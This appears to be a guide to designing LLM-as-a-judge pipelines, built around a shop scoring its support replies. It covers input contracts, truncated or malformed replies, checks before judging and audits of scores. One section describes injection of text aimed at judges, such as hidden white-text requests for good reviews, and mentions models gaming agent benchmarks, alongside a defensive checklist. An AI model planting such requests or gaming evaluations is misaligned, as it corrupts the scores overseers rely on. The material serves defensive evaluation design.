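The contract leaves out the order record because none of the three metrics depends on it. The shop's definition of completeness requires Tom to answer Maya's question about the fee, whether or not he refunded it. If the shop added an accuracy metric, the judge would need the parcel's tracking history and proof of the refund.

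Extra material can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The shop might also want to include an ideal reply for comparison. On news summaries, giving judges the article improved their precision, which is the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The exact figures may not carry over to support replies, and only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the standard they had set in advance. The shop should still test whether an ideal reply helps before including one.

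The contract needs a version number, which the shop should store with every score. *Position* (2026) describes evaluation software whose output format changed 13 times in five weeks, each time because a later analysis needed a field the original design lacked. Without version numbers, the shop could compare March's completeness scores with April's and not notice that the refund confirmation had been missing until April.

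The contract covers only what happens between the helpdesk and the judge. A reply that was already cut off when Tom sent it, or one that contains instructions to the judge, can satisfy every rule in the table, so it needs separate treatment.

### If layout also counts

The pipeline can remove extra blank lines without affecting the correct score for warmth, conciseness or completeness. If the shop also scores layout, the pipeline has to keep them, because they are part of what the judge is scoring. The contract would then have to preserve paragraphs, lists, bold type and the position of the refund confirmation.

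It would also have to specify the form in which the judge receives them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested people and LLM judges on the same 30 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair written in Markdown, a notation that marks bold type with asterisks. Four of the five judges almost always preferred the Markdown version, while people had no such strong preference. The paper describes the people and the judges as having seen the same formatting, but the people saw headings and bold type, while a language model receives the symbols. For a layout score, the shop could send a picture of the message as it appears on a customer's phone to a judge that can read images. The other judges could still receive the plain text.

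The contract also affects how the shop should interpret its robustness tests. RAND's layout tests add blank lines and extra spaces. If the pipeline removes them before the judge receives the text, the edited reply becomes identical to the original, and the judge will look perfectly robust to a change it never received. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) calls this a silent no-op and recommends checking for it in the exact prompt the scorer receives.

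Its limit is generous, since it allows almost 20% of edits to be lost this way. If 20 of the shop's 100 refund edits never reached the judge, sensitivity would be only 0.80 even if the judge responded to every edit it received. For directional tests, the shop should require every edit to reach the judge.

### What to withhold from the judge

TenetBench has one of the more careful published specifications of what a judge receives. Its judge decides whether an AI assistant's answer breaks a rule in a professional code, for example when a notary asks for help with a deed. The researchers list all 17 fields that the judge receives, including the wording of the rule, the scenario, the request and the answer. They withhold three others: the label each request was meant to earn, the area of harm it belongs to and a field called risk mode. They do this on the principle that the judge shouldn't see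 any label that the pipeline created to sort its own material.

Withholding a field doesn't always hide the information in it. Risk mode has the same value in all 6,866 records, so there was nothing to hide. The area of harm is identical to the type of harm, another published field, so a judge that received the type would also have the area. The shop would have this problem if it withheld the staff member's name, because Tom signs his replies. Removing the signature would change the reply and perhaps its warmth. The shop could instead swap the name for another and check that the score stays the same.

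Two of the 17 fields describe how the researchers designed the request to conflict with the rule, and the prompt tells the judge not to base its verdict on them. When the researchers removed these fields, a net 6% of 700 verdicts changed from a violation to no violation, three times the limit they had set in advance. No verdicts changed when they repeated the judgments with the fields in place, so run-to-run variation can't explain the shift. Leaving information out is therefore more reliable than telling a judge to ignore it.

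The two fields may have made the judge more accurate. The researchers compared its verdicts with and without them on 1,200 answers that people had also labelled. The two versions disagreed on 83 answers, and people agreed with the judge that had the fields on 60 of these and with the other on 17. But the people had also seen the fields, which may have influenced them in the same way as the judge.

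The shop could easily make this mistake when it tests its warmth judge. If a file is called "tom-colder.txt", the judge may give the reply a low score because of the name. Managers who see the same label may do the same, and their agreement with the judge would then look like evidence that it can recognise a cold reply. The shop should therefore hide the label from both the judge and the managers before they score anything.

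The judge also has to use what it receives. TenetBench tested this by taking 300 answers that the judge had said broke a rule and replacing each rule with one from a different profession. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" in 91% of cases, so it was clearly reading the rule. The shop could run a similar test by swapping Maya's message for one from a customer who wants to change an address. Tom's reply doesn't answer that message, so its completeness score should fall sharply. If the score doesn't fall, the shop can check the recorded input to see whether the new message reached the judge.

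## How a pipeline should treat incomplete, malformed or manipulative content

Suppose Tom presses send too early, and Maya receives a message that ends "It left the depot this morning and should reach". The judge's input satisfies the contract because the judge reads exactly what Maya read. One view is that the judge should notice the defect and give a low score, as Maya would. The other is that a program should find the defect first and apply a rule the shop chose in advance.

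The argument for relying on the judge is that no list of checks can cover every defect. Some rubrics include defects for the judge to look for. For example, the rubric in *RPRA* (2026) lists "ends abruptly" as a sign of an incoherent response.

The case for handling such content in the pipeline is that you can't tell from a low score why an answer received it. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a length limit cut off 65% of the answers to one set of exam questions and 57% to another. The judge usually gave the partial answers 0 or 1, below the 2 that counted as correct. Those scores were fair to the text, but as a measure of the models' knowledge they were partly distorted by the length limit.

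Telling the judge about a defect may not be enough either. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied AI agents that query online databases, some of which ignore a misspelled search filter without reporting an error. A program ran extra queries to check for this, and an LLM judge then gave a verdict. Errors fell sharply only when the judge saw the program's results and the software enforced the verdict. When the verdict was only advice to the agent, about 71% of answers were wrong, with or without the program's results. When the software enforced it, 70.8% were wrong without the results and 6.1% with them.

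### Five judges and 35 cut-off replies

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. They made three versions of each model, each with a different amount of training data. Five judges scored every version's replies to the same 200 practice scenarios.

The researchers limited replies to 1,536 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), about three times the typical length. The Granite model never reached the limit. One version of the Qwen model reached it in 24 replies and another in 11. Unlike Tom's, nearly all of these replies contained the feedback and then ran on with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the limit.

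The judges scored all 35 replies on every metric, except that Gemma gave no correctness score for three and no completeness score for five. The table compares the 35 replies' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of the other 365 replies from the same two versions.

| Judge | Instruction following | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.816 → 0.636 | 0.990 → 0.607 | 0.854 → 0.800 |
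| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.864 → 0.693 | 0.992 → 0.979 | 0.947 → 0.914 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.992 → 0.629 | 0.998 → 0.629 | 0.939 → 0.892 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.955 → 0.271 | 0.981 → 0.436 | 0.846 → 0.829 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.991 → 0.714 | 0.988 → 0.479 | 0.781 → 0.807 |

All five judges gave the cut-off replies lower scores for instruction following, so judges can recognise this kind of defect. But the drop ranged from 0.171 to 0.684, and the Granite judge's relevance scores hardly changed even though many of the replies contained unrelated text. If a team relies on the judge to penalise the defect, the size of the penalty will depend on which judge it uses.

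GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off replies slightly higher on completeness, by 0.026. This may not be the failure that DeShong and colleagues call it, because their rubric measures whether a reply covers the important clinical points, and a reply can cover them all before it starts repeating itself. The difference is also small, and no dental expert has graded the replies. Either way, completeness scores are a poor way to detect cut-off text.

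### How 24 replies can shift an average

If a share f of the replies is cut off, including them changes the model's average by:

change = f × (average of cut-off replies − average of other replies)

For the Qwen version with 24 cut-off replies, f is 24/200, or 0.12. With Claude as the judge, instruction following changes by 0.12 × (0.271 − 0.955) = −0.082. With Granite as the judge, it changes by only −0.021.

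This calculation assumes that the 24 replies scored like all 35, and that the other 176 scored like all 365. This is slightly off, since it predicts an average of 0.873 under Claude and the actual average was 0.890. Attributing the change to the cut-offs also assumes that the cut-off replies would have scored like the rest if they had been complete. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the same product to audit cut-off answers and calls it an upper bound. However, the product would be too low if the cut-off answers would have scored above average when complete.

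A change of 0.08 is large compared with the differences between the two coaching models. The matching Granite version averaged 0.992 under Claude. The table shows how the estimated gap between the two models depends on how the researchers handle the 24 replies.

| Treatment of the 24 replies | Estimated average for Qwen | Gap to Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as written | 0.873 | 0.119 |
| Leave them out | 0.955 | 0.037 |
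| Give each one 0 | 0.840 | 0.152 |

Excluding the cut-off replies also changed the study's conclusions. At this training size, the Granite model met the study's standard for being better than the Qwen model on both instruction following and relevance, but on neither with those replies excluded. Students would have received the rambling replies, so excluding them makes the Qwen model look better than it is. A developer deciding whether the Qwen model's coaching is worth repairing would still want the result without them.

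### Checks before judging

The shop could run these checks in order, so that later ones don't waste effort on text that has already failed.

| Check | What it catches | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty text | A blank reply, or one with only spaces | A reply that consists of a photo |
| 2. Stop reason and ending | A reply that a length limit cut short | A reply that had already made all its points |
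| 3. Error messages and refusals | "Something went wrong" in place of a reply | Tom explaining an error message, or rightly refusing a refund |
| 4. Encoding and invisible characters | "Â£4.95" in place of "£4.95" | Emoji and scripts that use invisible joining characters |
| 5. Duplicates | One reply recorded twice | A standard reply sent to two customers |
| 6. Boundaries | A reply that the judge could mistake for part of its instructions | A reply that happens to contain the boundary marker |
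| 7. Text addressed to the judge | A request for a high score | "Please rate us five stars" |

A model's reply usually comes with a stop reason, a label that indicates whether the model finished or hit a limit. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, used this label to count every answer that reached the limit. The pipeline has to save the stop reason when the reply arrives. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) could not count cut-off answers in its original data because nobody had recorded the stop reasons.

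That project had also shortened the text in two other places. The software saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, and the judge's program cut its inputs again. A 200-character limit would remove the delivery date, the refund and the offer of a replacement from Tom's full reply. The researchers have since removed the second cut. Their software now checks that each prompt fits the judge's context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and all 4,128 prompts did.

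Truncating an overlong prompt may make the judge less accurate. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found lower accuracy on code examples whose prompts were truncated, although longer examples may also be harder to judge.

Messages from human staff have no stop reason, so the shop would have to check how they end. A rule that every reply must end with a full stop would flag Tom's original reply, which ends with his name, so a missing full stop is a reason to review a reply but not to reject it.

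The third check can't rely on error codes. In the study of agents and databases, 10 of 15 databases returned a success code and the unfiltered count for at least one misspelled filter. In the shop, a drafting program might also report success after saving an error message as the reply. A search for known error messages would catch this, but a person should look at the matches.

The result of one check sometimes explains the result of another. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks* traced its worst case of cut-off answers to a model that sometimes produced endless strings of stacked accents. A higher length limit would only have let the model produce more of them. The duplicate check comes after the encoding check because two copies of a reply may differ only in how the software stored the pound sign. Requiring message numbers to match as well as text would prevent most false alarms from standard replies.

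### Text addressed to the judge

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* that text addressed to a judge can sway its verdict, and that filters like those tested in RobustJudge miss some cases. For example, a researcher could hide a request for a good review in a paper by writing it in white letters on a white page, where an AI reviewer would read it but a human wouldn't.

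Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, offer a defensive checklist for people who build tests of AI agents. They based it on past cases in which models had gamed such tests, and then built BenchJack, software that looks for the same kinds of flaw. Five of its 30 items concern LLM judges:

1. Mark clearly where the judged text begins and ends.
2. Remove or neutralise content that looks like an instruction.
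3. Require the judge to answer in a fixed format.
4. Have the judge assess extracted features, such as specific claims, instead of the whole record.
5. Compare the judge's scores with rule-based checks where possible.

The shop can adopt the first and third items for every metric. If a reply contains the boundary marker, the program can choose a different marker and leave the reply unchanged.

The second item is riskier because support replies are full of instructions. A crude filter might delete "reply here and I'll send a replacement by courier", which would lower the completeness score. The fourth and fifth items suit completeness but not warmth. A program can look for a delivery date and a refund, but a list of the facts in Tom's reply would leave out most of what makes it warm.

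The checklist also recommends running an agent that returns only empty responses. Any task that scores an empty response above zero is flawed. The shop's scale starts at 1, so a blank reply should receive a 1 or no score at all. The conciseness judge could easily fail this test, because a blank reply contains no unnecessary sentences and might earn a 5.

The shop should do this run twice, once with the empty-text check on to confirm that nothing reaches the judge, and once with it off to see what scores the judge would give if the check failed. A second set of replies could say only "Thank you for contacting us", since *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* cites research in which responses without content won favourable verdicts.

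### Auditing the scores

Defects can also appear after the judge has read the text. DeShong and colleagues expected 8,400 scores from each judge and looked for four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example from the dental study | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores | Gemma left out 137, affecting 125 of 1,200 replies | Retry, then report how many are still missing |
| Off-scale scores | Qwen3.8-27B gave 671 scores between the permitted levels | Keep the raw score and round a copy |
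| Constant scores | GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply 1.0 for instruction following in four of six sets | Test the judge on damaged replies |
| Duplicated scores | None | Check whether the parser copied one metric into another |

Retrying doesn't always help. The local judges ran at temperature zero, and the same items failed again when the researchers reran them. *RPRA* has a separate prompt that asks the judge to correct an evaluation the parser couldn't read.

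Missing scores are a problem when they aren't random. Gemma's scores were missing more often on longer prompts, so analyzing only the replies that every judge scored leaves out some of the longest ones. The shop can calculate how much the missing scores could matter by replacing them all with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. Gemma was missing 57 of 1,200 correctness scores, so its average could vary by 0.048. That is more than the largest difference in correctness between the two coaching models under any judge in the main comparison, which was 0.036.

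The off-scale scores did less harm. Rounding them to the nearest permitted level changed no average by more than 0.015.

Constant scores may be correct. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply the same score in only four sets, the four that had no cut-off replies. Its averages on the other two were 0.960 and 0.973, so it could evidently give lower scores where they were warranted.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program for improving prompts that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer had the required format. The parser gave each unreadable reply a 3 on every quality. These 3s were closer on average to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt. A check for constant scores would have caught this serious fault.

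Other failures look more like valid output. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one judge often returned a correctly formatted but empty answer. This happened in more than 60% of its replies in Polish and 80% in Dutch when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The shop's parser should therefore check for a score as well as a valid format.

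### Recording failed judge calls

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used a judge to decide whether models had responded safely to the same prompts over many repetitions. If the call to the judge failed or the judge's reply had no recoverable label, the software recorded "unknown" and counted the model's response as a failure. This never happened in 72,620 judgments, so the rule had no effect on the results.

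Counting unknowns as failures is a cautious choice for safety, where a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. It makes less sense for warmth, because an outage on the judge's server has no bearing on how warm Tom's reply is. The shop should record "judge failed" as its own category. Wang and colleagues warn against silently dropping failed tasks from the total, and a separate category avoids that without counting the failure against the text.

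The number of failed calls can depend on how strictly the software reads the judge's replies. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a strict parser rejected 211 of 612 replies because the judge had put formatting marks around its answer. Broadwater's software would have removed those marks and read the answer. The strict parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under one set of criteria and 23 of 306 under another, so dropping the rejected replies would have left very unequal samples. The researchers counted these replies as invalid and kept them in the total.

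Saving the judge's raw replies lets a team correct a parser later without paying for new judgments, and it makes an audit possible. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) re-parsed all 486,620 of its judge's replies and found that almost all had the required format.

An audit should check for scores that are too low as well as too high. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, used fixed rules to pick out suspicious positive scores and a second judge to review them. It reset 143 scores to zero because the evidence didn't support them, including some for tasks that had run out of time. Because the procedure reviewed only positive scores, it could lower an agent's result but never raise it. The shop should also review suspiciously low scores, such as a 1 for completeness on a reply that contains a date and a refund.

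### When cleaning changes the quality being scored

Suppose Tom adds a birthday-cake emoji after the words about Maya's sister and puts the delivery date in bold. A common cleaning step would remove both. The warmth judge would then not see a friendly touch, the layout judge would not see the most useful formatting in the message, and their low scores would apply to the cleaned text rather than the reply Tom sent.

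Keeping everything can also be wrong, because email code or an invisible sentence that Maya never saw could distract the judge. Cleaning should bring the judge's input closer to what the reader saw. The pipeline should therefore repair "Â£4.95" if Maya saw "£4.95", and leave it alone if she saw the garbled version.

The shop can store the original and prepare a separate copy for each metric, as it would for layout. To test whether a cleaning step such as removing emoji is harmless, it could treat the step as another edit and compare its flip rate with the repeat flip rate.

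### Altering, flagging, excluding or failing

Once a check has found a defect, the shop has four options.

| Treatment | When it is right | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the text | The pipeline caused the defect and the original is recoverable, or the reader couldn't see the material | Removing something that affects the score |
| Flag it and score it anyway | The check is unsure, or the defect matters only to some metrics | Nobody reads the flags |
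| Exclude it | The pipeline lost content that nobody can recover | The remaining replies may be easier or better |
| Score it as a failure | The writer or model caused the defect and the reader received it | One average combines two different problems |

Whether a pipeline excludes gibberish or counts it as a failure can change a comparison substantially. Broadwater counted it as a failure. GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, and Gemma 3N E4B almost never did. With gibberish included, Gemma failed about 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS, but without it the ratio was about 11.4. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the same categories but doesn't count pure gibberish as a failure. Before judging, its software also labels a response as gibberish if it is extremely short, repetitive or full of symbols. Both rules are defensible, because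 gibberish is harmless as safety advice but useless as an answer. Readers need to know which rule the researchers used.

Failing a cut-off answer makes sense when the length limit is part of the system under test. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, counted a response as incorrect if the model used all 32,768 allowed tokens without reaching an answer. The score then depends on the limit. In *GVS5H*, raising the limit for one model from about 128,000 tokens to 250,000 raised its score from 66.8% to 70.0%. Counting only the runs that produced some code gave 71.8%. Reporting such figures together shows how much of a low score comes from missing answers.

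For subjective metrics, the shop should decide this separately for each score. The reply that ends "should reach" deserves a low score for completeness because Maya received no date and no answer about her fee. It still contains the apology and mentions the birthday, so an automatic 1 for warmth would be wrong. The pipeline should flag the reply and let the warmth judge score it. If the helpdesk export had cut off a reply that Maya received in full, the shop should restore the original or, if it can't, exclude the reply from every metric.

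The same reasoning applies when a reply contains a request for a high score. If Maya can't see the request, the pipeline can remove it from the judge's copy and report it. If she can see it, removing it would change the reply, so a person should score that reply.
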